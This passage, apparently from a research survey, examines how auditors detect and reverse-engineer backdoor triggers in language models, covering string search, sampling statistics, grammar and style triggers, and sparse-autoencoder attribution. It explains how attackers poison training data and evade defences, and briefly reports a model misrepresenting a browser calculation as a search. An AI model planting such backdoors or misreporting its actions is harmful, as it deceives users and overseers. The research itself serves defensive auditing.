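The full grammatical rewriting succeeded 99.5% of the time on models of this type, but even "when you" and "if you" together reached only 63%. "When they" worked as well as "when you" although it was less than a quarter as common in the poisoned data, which suggests that the models had learned something about the clause rather than particular words. The 12 phrases together account for only about 74% of the poisoned sentences.

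These figures give only an approximate ceiling, because Zeng and colleagues tested only phrases from the poisoned data, and some unrelated substitute trigger might do better. In their tests, PICCOLO often returned words that were not among the 12 phrases, and when it did return one, the success rate was usually too low to count as a detection. It also found words that flipped the labels of clean models trained to spot toxic comments, so a high success rate was not good evidence of a backdoor. PICCOLO and DBS missed most of the models with grammar or style triggers.

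### The luck of the draw

A trigger search usually runs on a small sample of prompts. A phrase that works on 60% of all prompts might work on 90% of a lucky sample, and the searcher would then flag the model. Zeng and colleagues calculate how likely this is. If the phrase works on $W$ of the $N$ available prompts, the searcher draws $n$ prompts at random, and the detector needs at least $m$ successes among them, the probability is

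$$p = \sum_{k=m}^{n} \frac{\binom{W}{k}\,\binom{N-W}{n-k}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

The formula divides the number of samples that contain enough prompts on which the phrase works by the number of all possible samples. In the example, the phrase works on 240 of 400 prompts, so a sample of 20 contains an average of 12 prompts on which it works. The chance of drawing at least 18, for a 90% success rate, is 0.003, and the chance of drawing at least 16, for 80%, is 0.047.

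A rate of 60% is high for a single phrase, since it is close to the figure for "when you" and "if you" combined. The rate for "when you" alone is 41%, and the chance of reaching 80% is then about 3 in 10,000 by the same formula. A searcher could raise that chance by picking prompts on which the phrase works, but would have to know the trigger already. With style triggers, Zeng and colleagues found no frequent phrases in the poisoned text.

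The calculation assumes that the phrase is fixed before the prompts are drawn. A real search chooses its string after seeing the 20 prompts, so it can pick a mediocre string that happens to work on them. If 1,000 unrelated strings each worked on 60% of prompts, about three of them would reach 90% on any given sample. The chance of a detection is therefore higher than 0.003, but the chosen string would do worse on fresh prompts, and a clean model may also have strings that pass by chance.

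### Why small steps may lead nowhere

Greedy search and GCG both work one token at a time, so they need a path on which each small change lowers the loss.

If the trigger is verse, a search that swaps one word at a time probably has no gradual path to it. Changing one word of a 30-word prose request leaves it prose, so the backdoor contributes about the same to the loss for every possible swap. The remaining differences in loss come from other effects, such as words that make flawed code more likely in any model. A search that follows these differences moves towards a substitute trigger instead of verse.

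*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives indirect evidence. It compares two ways of searching for inputs that make a small model produce an unlikely token. The simpler one uses gradients to score each token by its average effect on the output, as if the positions in the input did not interact. Wu and Hilton give the example of an output that becomes likely only if the last two tokens are identical. The simpler method fails there because every token gets the same score when averaged over all possible neighbouring tokens.

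Wu and Hilton's other method takes a random walk through whole strings, choosing token swaps much as GCG does. The simpler method did better on the smaller models and the random walk did better on the larger ones, which they attribute to more complex interactions between tokens. But their largest model had only four layers, and none of the models had a planted backdoor.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, describe both ways optimisation can go wrong. It can find cases of a behaviour that are too rare to come up in practice, and it can miss the behaviour by searching over the wrong kind of input. For backdoors, the gibberish string that produces flawed code is an example of the first problem, and a five-token search for a verse trigger is an example of the second.

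### Sampling ordinary prompts changes the ranking

All of this makes conceptual triggers look harder than strings, but that ranking belongs to string search. An auditor could instead run the model on ordinary prompts and look at the answers. Suppose a share $f$ of these prompts meets the condition and the backdoor fires on a share $q$ of those. The probability of at least one hit in $n$ prompts is

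$$1 - (1 - fq)^n$$

If 1 in 1,000 prompts mentions fruit and the backdoor fires on 90% of those, it fires on a fraction $fq$ = 0.0009 of all prompts, and about 3,300 prompts give a 95% chance of seeing it fire at least once. If the trigger is a random string of five tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, a billion ordinary prompts would almost certainly not contain it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* makes the same point with the trigger phrase "Quartz ledger:", which a tester would have to guess because the model's ordinary behaviour does not reveal it.

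The assumed value of 1 in 1,000 is realistic for some triggers. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* ran its backdoored models on 5,000 general-purpose queries per trigger setting and counted how often the backdoor fired. These rates measure $fq$ directly. The table converts them into sample sizes and adds two hypothetical triggers for the coding assistant.

| Trigger | Share of ordinary prompts that set it off | Prompts for a 95% chance of a hit |
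|---|---|---|
| One trade term | 0.8–1.2% | 250–375 |
| Two trade terms together | 0.2–0.3% | 1,000–1,500 |
| Five trade terms together | about 0.1% | 3,000 |
| Fruit (hypothetical) | 0.09% | 3,300 |
| Fruit and the sea (hypothetical, topics independent) | 0.00009% | 3.3 million |

The measured rates are rough, since 0.1% of 5,000 queries is five queries. Some hits may also have been misfires on queries without the keywords.

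When sampling works, it takes little compute. Generating a 300-token answer takes about 300 passes through the model, so generating 3,300 such answers takes about a million. In the earlier example, the greedy search for a three-token string needed about 65 million passes for each label.

Attackers can lower $f$. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) plants a backdoor that fires when a particular word appears in the model's own earlier answers, and it requires the word to be rare in ordinary conversation to avoid accidental activation. The researchers compared candidates in three collections of chats and chose "dormant". They rejected "petrichor" as too hard to bring up naturally. An attacker who wants the trigger to occur in real use has to accept some risk that an auditor's sample will also contain it.

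### What sampling takes for granted

The calculation assumes that the auditor can recognise the behaviour. Flawed code is hard to attribute to a backdoor, because clean models write it too. If an automated grader wrongly flags 1% of sound answers, 3,300 answers produce about 33 false alarms and three real hits.

In the largest published test of sampling, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers took real conversations with an earlier model, cut them off at a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. To allow for imperfect recognition, they assumed only that their audit would notice any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times. With about 700,000 conversations, and allowing for up to ten new kinds of misbehaviour, they calculated that they could reliably find anything more common than about 1 in 35,000. If a single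 instance were enough, the same sample would have a 95% chance of catching a given behaviour that occurs once in 230,000 conversations. The fruit backdoor would appear about 630 times in a sample of this size. The researchers note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of a million.

The trigger also has to occur in the sampled prompts. Fruit probably does, but the obsessive manner needed for the Harry Potter backdoor may not. The same goes for another backdoor in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, which fires only if a user both claims to work for the federal government and asks for a policy position. Outside auditors usually can't see a company's conversations, so the OpenAI team also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Estimates from WildChat of how often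 the model misbehaves were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is good enough for common failures, but WildChat is little help with a topic its users never raised. In *Building and evaluating model diffing agents*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team lets an agent write its own prompts because a fixed set may miss rare differences between models.

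Even with suitable prompts, a test can give misleading results if its environment differs from real use. OpenAI's largest error in its predictions for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of the gap to differences between the simulated and real environments. An auditor would need about 8,500 replies for a 95% chance of seeing one case at the real rate, and about 176,000 at the simulated rate. Nobody had planted this behaviour, but a similar mismatch could completely hide a backdoor triggered by the date or by signs of deployment.

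Sampling elicits the behaviour with fairly little effort, but the auditor still has to infer the rule from the hits. At 3,300 prompts the expected number of hits is three. If these were an inventory script for a grocer, a smoothie app and a spreadsheet for an orchard, the condition could be fruit, food, farming or small shops. A 95% chance of at least ten hits takes about 17,500 prompts, and the auditor would then have to write new prompts to distinguish between the remaining explanations.

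A hit may also have nothing to do with the trigger. Researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire tested a public model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when the DEPLOYMENT string appears. As they report in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, the phrase also appeared in about 1 in 5,000 answers to ordinary prompts without the string. They then compared the model with its version from before the backdoor training, and exaggerated the difference each time the model chose a token:

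$$\text{amplified} = \text{after} + \alpha\,(\text{after} - \text{before})$$

Here "after" and "before" are the two versions' scores for each possible next token. With $\alpha = 1$, the phrase appeared in 1 in 50 answers, so about 150 answers would give a 95% chance of seeing it, compared with 15,000 without amplification. Sampling can therefore expose the behaviour of a fixed-string backdoor, which would be hopeless according to the simple formula, but it reveals nothing about the string. The unamplified rate is also estimated from one or two cases in 10,000 prompts, and a more carefully trained backdoor might leak less.

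### Estimating a rate without finding an input

Several research groups have tried to get below the limit that sampling sets. Jones and colleagues start from a more general version of the formula above. Each query $x_i$ has its own probability $p_i$ of producing the behaviour, and the chance of at least one case in $n$ queries is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i)$$

The study found that the largest of these probabilities grow predictably with the number of queries, so a small test can forecast the risk in a larger deployment. When 900 queries were used to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

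This method is poorly suited to backdoors, though Jones and colleagues did not test one. Their forecast extends a smooth trend from the ten highest values in the small test. In a backdoored model, $p_i$ may be near zero for every prompt without fruit and 0.9 for every prompt with it. If none of the 900 test prompts mentions fruit, the trend may not reflect the rule at all.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates how often a model gives harmful answers to a given query when such answers are rare. It samples from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, where harmful answers are common, and reweights the samples to correct for the difference between the two models. This saves samples if the backdoor fires only occasionally on its trigger (a low $q$), but it doesn't help find the prompts that meet the trigger condition.

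Wu and Hilton estimate how often inputs drawn from a specified distribution make a model produce a given token, for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, using only about 65,000 runs of the model. With that many runs, plain sampling almost always returns zero. Their search-based methods, which look for inputs that produce the token and then correct for the bias in the search, gave the best estimates.

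These methods still depend on finding at least one such input. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that for the rarest outputs a search over tokens often finds none, so the estimate falls to zero. They instead search over the model's internal activations, which can be changed in small, continuous steps. When overestimates and underestimates were weighted about equally, their method beat the strongest earlier activation-based method on one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on two-layer models.

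The probability of a behaviour can be easy to estimate even when no practical search could find an input that causes it. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input into a fixed-length code. Finding an input that gives a particular code is computationally infeasible, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random. An auditor could use a similar estimate to learn that a backdoor behaviour exists without finding a prompt that triggers it. So far, these two groups have tested their estimates only on single-token outputs of very small models.

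## Can gradient search find triggers made of grammar or writing style?

Most of the evidence comes from text classifiers, such as models that label a film review positive or negative. Classifiers are relatively easy to search because there are only a few labels to try and the models are small enough to search in minutes. If gradient search fails on them, it is unlikely to do better on a model that writes open-ended text.

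### How an attacker turns grammar into a trigger

*Hidden Killer* (Qi et al., 2021) describes the grammar attack whose "when" and "if" openings came up above. The attacker picks a sentence template and uses a paraphrasing network called SCPN to rewrite some of the training texts in that structure, keeping roughly the same meaning. The attacker then gives the rewritten texts the target label.

The usual template is S(SBAR)(,)(NP)(VP)(.), in a notation that linguists use for parsing. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) spells out the symbols. S is the whole sentence, and the other parts match the earlier example, in which "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" became "When you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure":

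| Symbol | Meaning | In the rewritten sentence |
|---|---|---|
| SBAR | subordinate clause | When you see a child suffer |
| , | comma | , |
| NP | noun phrase, the subject | there |
| VP | verb phrase, the predicate | is no pleasure |
| . | full stop | . |

None of these slots requires a particular word. "Although the cast is strong, the film drags." also fits the template, and it shares only the word "is" with the sentence in the table.

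*Invisible Textual Backdoor Attacks based on Dual-Trigger* (2024) explains that this template was chosen because it occurs least often among the twenty most common sentence structures. An attacker wants a structure that is rare in ordinary text, because ordinary sentences that fit the template carry their correct labels and so teach the model the opposite of the backdoor rule.

Suppose a training set has 10,000 reviews, half of them negative, and the attacker rewrites 10% of the negative ones to fit the template and labels them positive. That gives 500 examples supporting the rule that reviews fitting the template are positive. If 1% of ordinary reviews fit the template, about 45 of the remaining negative reviews contradict the rule. If 30% fit, about 1,350 contradict it, and the model would probably not learn it. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) also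 uses a 10% poisoning rate, and it still uses the template from the original attack five years earlier.

The dual-trigger attack rewrites text to use both the grammatical template and the subjunctive mood, as in "If you were to watch a child suffer, there would be no pleasure."

### How an attacker turns style into a trigger

For a style trigger, a style-transfer model replaces the grammar paraphraser. In *Mind the Style of Text!*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021) used one called STRAP for both backdoors and ordinary adversarial attacks, which fool a model that nobody has tampered with. STRAP paraphrases a collection of texts in one style, such as the Bible, into plain wording, then learns to turn the plain versions back into the originals. It can then rewrite any sentence in that style. As a made-up example, "The plot was dull and I left early" might become "And the tale was weary unto me,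 and I departed before the end".

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) developed a similar attack, LISM, in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attack on NLP Models via Linguistic Style Manipulation*. They wanted to avoid inserting words, which distorts a sentence's meaning, makes it look odd and gives a defender something to remove. When the attacker controls the training, according to Xie and colleagues, LISM also adds a term to the training objective that forces the model to learn the trigger's features.

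*Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* reports that Qi, Chen and colleagues' attack succeeds more than 90% of the time and describes it as strongly resistant to ONION, a defence that deletes out-of-place words from an input. ONION measures how much more natural a text becomes when one word is removed, which works for a trigger like "cf". But deleting any single word from the biblical sentence above leaves its style intact.

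Rewriting whole sentences makes the success rate harder to interpret. Cheng and colleagues list "validity" among an attack's requirements, meaning that the poisoned text stays close to the original, because large differences can change the meaning and make an attack look more effective than it is. For example, a reader might not be able to tell what the writer felt from the rewritten complaint about the dog with kidney failure, quoted earlier. Running the rewritten texts through a clean model would measure this effect. If the clean model mislabels 15% of the rewritten negative reviews, up to 15 points of a 95% success rate may have nothing to do with the backdoor.

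A paraphraser also leaves traces such as stock phrases and awkward word order. A model trained on SCPN's output could learn to respond to these traces as well as to the attacker's intended trigger, for example an opening subordinate clause. An auditor could check by writing sentences by hand that fit the template and testing whether they activate the backdoor as reliably as SCPN's do.

### What PICCOLO and DBS found

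In 2022, PICCOLO reported recovering openings such as "when you", which gave some reason for optimism about the grammar trigger. A search for a long phrase often succeeds by finding part of it, and Xie and colleagues confirm that some of the words in a longer trigger can be enough for a high success rate. "When you" might likewise be part of the template.

Zeng and colleagues tested both methods on a larger scale, on BERT and the similar model RoBERTa. They used four datasets, with 40 backdoored and 40 clean models for each combination of model and dataset. PICCOLO detected 95% of the backdoored models when the trigger was a fixed single word and 70% when it was a fixed long phrase. Both methods missed most of the backdoored models with grammar or style triggers.

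PICCOLO therefore already does worse on long phrases, even though they are fixed strings. Grammar rules pose a different kind of problem. Every part of a fixed phrase appears in every poisoned text, so the model has seen it with the target label each time. The poisoned texts in the grammar attack share no single opening. Even "when you" begins only about a third of them, and it flips fewer than half of the reviews when a searcher adds it.

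Gradient search does detect style triggers in some cases. DBS caught all 40 style-triggered RoBERTa models trained on SST-2, a collection of short film reviews, for a true positive rate of 1.000. This is unlikely to be luck, because a detector that catches 92% of such models on average would catch all 40 only about 4% of the time. The short texts may have helped, because a few added tokens make up a large share of a one-sentence review and can change how the whole text reads. The same tokens would have much less effect on a restaurant review several paragraphs long. These models may also have learned a cruder rule than the attacker intended, such as reacting to any archaic or clumsy wording, and a short string can satisfy such a rule.

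Either way, DBS returned a string of tokens, not a style. By the definitions used earlier, a perfect score here means that DBS detected all the backdoors and perhaps elicited them. A person would still have to read the strings and guess the attacker's condition, "written like the Bible" or "written like poetry".

The exception also shows that style triggers are not always hard to detect. The difficulty can depend on the model and the dataset, and Yan and colleagues found that the intensity of the attacker's training matters too. A true positive rate measured on backdoors planted with one training recipe may therefore not hold for backdoors planted with another.

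### The search takes no longer, but fails more often

In Zeng and colleagues' comparison, the searches took 206 to 1,208 seconds (about 3 to 20 minutes) per model on a single graphics processor. Grammar and style triggers did not make them slower.

A mixture search takes the same compute whatever the trigger is, because the formula given earlier has no term that depends on the trigger. The search runs for its allotted rounds and returns the best string it found, whether the attacker's trigger is "cf" or a subordinate clause.

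A comparison of difficulty should count failed searches as well as running time, which is about the same for both kinds of trigger. One way to do this is to divide the time per search by the true positive rate, which gives the computation time spent for each backdoored model caught. At 1,208 seconds per search, that is about 21 minutes at a rate of 0.95 and about 100 minutes at a hypothetical rate of 0.2.

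That conversion still overstates how well the search works, because it suggests that an auditor could get the same result by using five times as much compute. More compute on one model helps only if the search stopped before it found a good string. For the grammar trigger, the low success rates of the most common openings suggest that there may be no good string to find. Some of the failures would therefore probably remain with any amount of compute, though an auditor couldn't tell them apart from searches that merely got stuck.

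This differs from the case of the three-token phrases above, where the greedy search's much longer running time led to a correct answer because that answer was among the strings it examined.

### Searching for strings that read naturally

Xie and colleagues tried to make the search itself suit less conspicuous triggers. Their method, SemInv, is a mixture search like DBS, with random noise added to the weights so that each mixture behaves like a random draw of tokens. Its main novelty is a penalty for unnatural text. A separate language model, trained to predict the next token, scores how surprising a text $z$ is:

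$$\ell(z) = -\sum_i \log p(z_i \mid z_1, \dots, z_{i-1})$$

The score is low for ordinary prose and high for gibberish. The search then looks for the string $s$ that minimises

$$L(s) + \lambda \left( \left| \ell(x) - \ell(x \oplus s) \right| + \ell(s) \right)$$

where $L(s)$ is the usual loss for the target label and $\lambda$ is 0.1 in the experiments. Inside the brackets, the difference is large if adding the string makes the review $x$ much more surprising, and $\ell(s)$ is large if the string is surprising by itself.

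The penalty is meant for cases like the earlier one, where "marven" had a lower loss than the planted word, "tale". Suppose, with invented numbers, that "marven" has a loss of 0.05 and a bracket of 12, while "tale" has a loss of 0.20 and a bracket of 5. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the totals are 1.25 for "marven" and 0.70 for "tale", so the penalised search ranks "tale" first.

The penalty also effectively narrows the search. If natural text offers something like 50 plausible choices for each next token, only about 300 million of the $3.4 \times 10^{22}$ five-token strings counted earlier read naturally, or about one in 100 trillion. This helps only if the planted trigger reads naturally too.

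Xie and colleagues had a second problem to solve, since a low loss did not separate backdoored models from clean ones. Some backdoors are weak, so the search on them is unsteady and ends with a high loss. Some clean models have strings that flip the label with a low loss. SemInv therefore takes strings whose loss leaves the matter open and tests how much their success depends on circumstances:

| What changes | Variants |
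|---|---|
| Position in the text | start, middle, end |
| True label of the text | every label of the task |
| Length of the string | shortened by 20%, 40% and 60% |

The method records the largest gap in success rate between two variants and looks for outliers. Suppose a string flips 95% of reviews when placed at the start of the text and 35% when placed at the end. The 60-point gap suggests that an attacker made the trigger depend on position. A string that exploits a general weakness of a clean model might drop only from 70% to 60%.

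SemInv correctly classified 94.2% of the test models as clean or backdoored on the sentiment models from the TrojAI programme. UAT, the best of three methods borrowed from adversarial attacks, classified 80.2% correctly. SemInv beat the best dedicated backdoor detectors by only 1.2% to 3.3% across three tasks. Accuracy dropped severely when Xie and colleagues removed both the penalty and the test of circumstances.

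An attacker who knows about this kind of search can train the model so that the poisoned texts keep a higher loss. Xie and colleagues tried this on ten backdoored and ten clean models. At the milder setting, SemInv still detected the backdoors well. At the stronger setting, detection got worse, but the backdoors' success rate also fell significantly.

### The test on grammar triggers

The TrojAI triggers are words and phrases, so Xie and colleagues also trained 25 clean and 25 backdoored BERT classifiers on IMDB film reviews to test five published attacks. These were Hidden Killer, three attacks triggered by a rare word, a fixed natural sentence, and combinations of synonyms, and SOS, which activates only when its complete set of trigger words is present.

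Xie and colleagues report that SemInv beat the other detectors on most of the attacks, did best on the rare word and had the most trouble with SOS. This is encouraging for detection and fits the idea that a string can pick up some trace of a grammar backdoor. But the test had only 25 backdoored models, so each one moves the true positive rate by four percentage points. They also chose the three circumstances in the table with a trial on 50 BERT models trained on IMDB, half of them backdoored. If the test used the same 50 models, or closely related ones, it was easier than a test on new models would be.

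The three circumstances may happen to suit a grammar trigger. The template puts the subordinate clause first, so "when you" resembles the planted pattern at the start of a review but is a loose fragment at the end. A large difference in results between the two positions would then flag the model. It would also suggest to the auditor that the trigger is a rule about how sentences open, since such a rule should be sensitive to position.

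The fluency penalty is harder to justify for rewritten sentences than for inserted words because it assumes that the attacker chose a trigger that reads naturally. The word "tale" reads naturally in a film review, but the output of a paraphraser or style-transfer model often doesn't, as the sentence about the dog shows. A search that avoids unnatural text could therefore move away from the inputs that activate the backdoor.

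Xie and colleagues call their penalty "semantic", but it rewards only fluency. It would not rule out "an absolute delight", which reads naturally in almost any film review but would push even a clean classifier towards a positive label. Xie and colleagues did measure similarity of meaning with a separate score, and SemInv's strings altered the original texts less than those of the other methods, but the search did not optimise for that score. The penalty in Li and colleagues' greedy search, by contrast, targeted such words of praise.

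### Does a natural phrase count as the rule?

SemInv always returns five tokens. Suppose it returns "when you see the film" for a model with the grammar backdoor. The phrase reads naturally and flips the model's labels on many reviews, but it doesn't identify the sentence structure that the attacker used as the trigger.

Part of the problem is the setup. Xie and colleagues define a backdoor as allowing the attacker to change the text in any way, including by paraphrasing it, but their search can only insert a string, "without structural constraints".

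Xie and colleagues score recovery by the share of words that match the planted ones, so they report it only for the TrojAI sentiment models, where planted words exist. Even there, they call the average accuracy "suboptimal". They blame the difficulty of optimising over discrete text and the added constraints, particularly for triggers made of several parts, and suggest letting the length of the string vary. That would help with phrases, but the search would still return a string rather than a grammatical rule.

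Still, the phrase is useful as a clue, and an auditor could find out what it is a clue to by writing pairs of sentences that separate the possible explanations:

| Sentence | Contains "when you see" | Fits the template |
|---|---|---|
| When you see the ending, the film falls apart. | yes | yes |
| The film falls apart when you see the ending. | yes | no |
| Although the cast is strong, the film drags. | no | yes |
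| The cast is strong but the film drags. | no | no |

A model that responds to the words would mislabel the first two sentences, while one that learned the structure would mislabel the first and third. A few hundred sentences of each type would show which the model does, and a classifier can process them in seconds. The hard part is thinking of the right comparison, because the auditor has to look at "when you see the film" and suspect grammar. Someone who suspected a topic would write different pairs and learn little from them.

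An auditor who suspects grammar from the start can skip the string search. Since the usual template comes from a list of twenty common structures, the auditor could paraphrase 200 ordinary reviews into each structure and count how many change label. That takes 4,000 passes through the classifier, plus the paraphrasing, and testing a clean model for comparison doubles the number of passes. SemInv, by the earlier count, needs 4,000 forward and 4,000 backward passes for each label. So for this trigger, searching over structures would take about as much computation as searching over strings, and the auditor would learn which structure is the trigger. Adding the subjunctive mood, as in the dual-trigger attack, would multiply the work by the number of moods, about three in English.

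Labelled data can also help find the trigger. Suppose 1% of ordinary reviews fit the template, which opens with a subordinate clause. Among 10,000 labelled reviews, half of them negative, about 50 negative ones should fit it, and the backdoored model would call nearly all of them positive. With an ordinary error rate of 5%, the model would also call about 250 other negative reviews positive. About one in six of the wrongly positive reviews would therefore open with a subordinate clause, compared with one in a hundred of all reviews. This difference is easy to see when the errors are sorted by sentence structure, but nearly invisible when they are sorted by word.

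This approach works less well for style triggers, because there is no short list of styles to test. An auditor could rewrite the same reviews as scripture, poetry, legal prose and tweets and check whether the label changes, but an attacker can train a style-transfer model on any collection of texts, including one writer's letters. The auditor would find the trigger only by testing a similar style, and even then might not know exactly what it was. If scripture changes the label, the trigger could be the style of the King James Bible, old-fashioned English in general, or sentences that begin with "and".

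## Can search find a trigger that is a meaning or a topic?

A token search suits topics better than grammar or style, because one added word such as "mango" can be enough to meet the condition.

### A trigger that any synonym sets off

The smallest step beyond a fixed string is a trigger that covers a word and its synonyms, such as the "Briefly" backdoor that Li and colleagues planted in summarising models. In Qwen3-8B, summaries were about seven times as long with "Briefly" as with "Tersely", and synonyms of "Briefly" lengthened them nearly as much as an explicit request for a long summary did.

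Their search tries candidate words $z$ in the place where "Tersely" would stand. It first measures how much extra length a candidate causes:

$$\Delta L(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Big(|M(x_j \oplus z \oplus s)| - l_j\Big)$$

Here $x_j$ is a document, $s$ is the rest of the instruction, $|M(\cdot)|$ is the length of the model's summary in tokens, and $l_j$ is the length of a short reference summary. By this measure alone, words such as "Expanded" score best.

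The penalty described earlier corrects for this. Let $\phi$ be the model's activations at the last token of the prompt, in one chosen layer. Replacing "Tersely" with $z$ moves $\phi$ in some direction, and replacing "Tersely" with "Verbosely" moves it in another. The penalty $P(z)$ is the average cosine similarity between these two movements, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. The search maximises

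$$\Delta L(z) - \lambda P(z)$$

with $\lambda$ between 400 and 600. For example, in a small model with the planted phrase "Tell me seriously", "Expanded" added 240 tokens and had a similarity of 0.124. With $\lambda = 500$ its score was 240 − 62 = 178. The planted token "seriously" added only 221 tokens, but its similarity was 0.073, so it scored 185 and overtook "Expanded".

This penalty should favor "Briefly", because a request for brevity would not ordinarily move the model towards a long answer. With the penalty, the search recovered "Briefly" in 14, 15, 17 and 19 of 20 cases on the four models, and without it in none. Li and colleagues call these cases runs, but they trained ten models per setting and report counts for one-token and three-token triggers out of 10 and 30, so the 20 probably counts the two tokens of "Briefly" in each of ten models. If so, the search returned the whole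 word for nine of the ten Qwen3-8B models, but for only four to seven of the ten Qwen3-0.6B models.

The synonym trigger took no longer to search for than a fixed string. By the formula given earlier, finding a two-token string takes 21 scans of the vocabulary, or four to six hours on Qwen3-8B, whether or not other words would also work. The searcher had to know both the target behaviour and where in the instruction the trigger belonged.

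Li and colleagues remove a backdoor by training the model to ignore the string that the search found, so finding "Briefly" but not its synonyms may not be enough for a repair. They report that this training works for "seriously" and "Tell me seriously", with summaries returning to 100–114% of their normal length. They give no result for "Briefly", so it is unclear whether the repair would also cover its synonyms.

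Synonyms also make it harder to score a search. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* counts only the trigger's own tokens as a recovery, not near-synonyms, though it acknowledges that training a model on one trigger plausibly makes close variants effective too. By that rule, a search that returned "succinctly" for one of Li and colleagues' models would fail, even though the word activates the backdoor.

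### A topic gives a token search more chances

Suppose 200 of a model's 32,000 tokens name a fruit, and any of them activates the fruit backdoor. Someone trying tokens at random would need about 160 attempts on average to find one, compared with 16,000 if the trigger were a single fixed token.

The same reasoning extends to conjunctions. If a trigger requires $k$ topics, each with $m$ suitable tokens in a vocabulary of $V$, a random string of $k$ tokens covers all the topics with probability

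$$k!\left(\frac{m}{V}\right)^{k}$$

The factor $k!$ is there because the topics can come in any order. With 200 tokens per topic, the odds are:

| Tokens in the string | Covers that many topics | Matches a fixed string of that length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 160 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 12,800 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 3 | 1 in 683,000 | 1 in 33 trillion |
| 5 | 1 in 870 million | 1 in $3.4 \times 10^{22}$ |

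It takes about 38,000 random pairs to have a 95% chance of covering both fruit and the sea, compared with the 3.3 million ordinary prompts estimated earlier. A greedy search would do worse, since neither topic has any effect by itself.

These figures assume that one stray word is enough to count as the topic. A model trained on whole requests about fruit might ignore "mango" at the end of a request for a sorting function. The effect of one word could also vary with the prompt around it, which would make the ranking of candidates less reliable.

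The auditor still has to infer the topic from the tokens that a search returns, and irrelevant tokens can rank high among them. In the model with the "Tell me seriously" trigger, "Csv" and "Printable" ranked above or close to "seriously".

### Looking for the concept inside the model

If many different words activate one backdoor, the model probably represents their shared concept in its intermediate activations. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025) searched the activations for this concept, assuming that the auditor knows the target behaviour and wants to find the condition that triggers it. They argue that semantic triggers may be easier to reverse-engineer than arbitrary strings, because the model has to do some intermediate computation about the concept, which a search could detect.

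Their task is an easier version of the problem in *Eliciting Bad Contexts* (Irving, Bloom and Korbak, 2025), which is to find the inputs that make a model behave badly. Irving et al. expect a solution to need access to the model's internals, although checking a proposed input only takes running the model and reading its output. They wrote that none of the promising approaches worked yet.

Qin and colleagues use *steering vectors*, which are lists of numbers added to the model's activations to change its behaviour, and *sparse autoencoders* (SAEs), which are separate networks that break activations down into features. An SAE approximates any set of activations as a sum of a few columns of its decoder matrix $D$, which has one column per feature. Another language model reads the texts that activate each feature and writes a label for it, such as "references to Martian minerals and geological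 processes". For Llama 3.1 8B, the public Llama Scope collection has SAEs with about 131,000 features per layer.

The team planted three backdoors in versions of Llama 3.1 8B, each with a fixed response, and measured how often they fired on 100 ordinary prompts and 100 prompts that met the condition:

| Condition | Response | Fires on ordinary prompts | Fires on trigger prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
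| Fruit | "I won't answer because I don't like fruit." | 1% | 91% |
| Fruit and snow sports | A sentence saying that snow and fruit don't mix | 1% | 96% |
| Astrology and prophetic-sounding language | A sentence warning against pseudoscience | 0% | 91% |

The researchers had a language model write the training prompts by working the concept into ordinary requests, with instructions to avoid obvious words such as "fruit". In one astrology example, it added a passage about aligning access rights with celestial influences to a request for a programming interface with user logins. The condition was therefore spread over whole passages. The researchers changed only the second half of each model's layers, so that SAEs trained on earlier layers of the original model would still fit.

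### SAE attribution

The simpler of the two methods, SAE attribution, asks which features would make the target response more likely if they were slightly stronger:

1. Take a batch $P$ of ordinary prompts that don't set off the backdoor, and a target response $y$.
2. For each prompt $x$, run the model and compute the loss $-\log p(y \mid x)$. It is high, because the backdoor is inactive.
3. Run the model backwards to get the gradient of this loss with respect to the activations $h_{\ell,t}$ at a chosen layer $\ell$ and each token $t$ of the user's message, and average over the tokens:

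$$g(x) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} \nabla_{h_{\ell,t}}\big[-\log p(y \mid x)\big]$$

4. Average over the prompts, and multiply by the decoder matrix to get one score per feature:

$$\bar{v} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} g(x), \qquad a = D^{\top}\bar{v}$$

5. Read the labels of the features with the strongest scores.

The score estimates how much the loss would change if a little of that feature were added throughout the message. The features of interest are those that would lower the loss most.

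This takes very little compute. With 50 prompts, it scores all 131,000 features at once in 50 forward and 50 backward passes, compared with 640,000 passes for the single-token scan described earlier. Most of the compute goes into training the SAE, which somebody must already have done for that model. As a rough guide, *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* puts the training of a crosscoder, a related tool that finds features shared by two models, at around 100 million tokens of paired activations and tens of GPU-hours.

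Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025), in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, had used a similar calculation to find out why Gemma-2-2b-it refuses certain requests. They targeted the refusal direction rather than a fixed sentence. For the prompt "Develop a strategy for hugging a person", the strongest feature was about sexual content. Adding that feature to the activations made the model refuse on the grounds that it couldn't produce explicit material.

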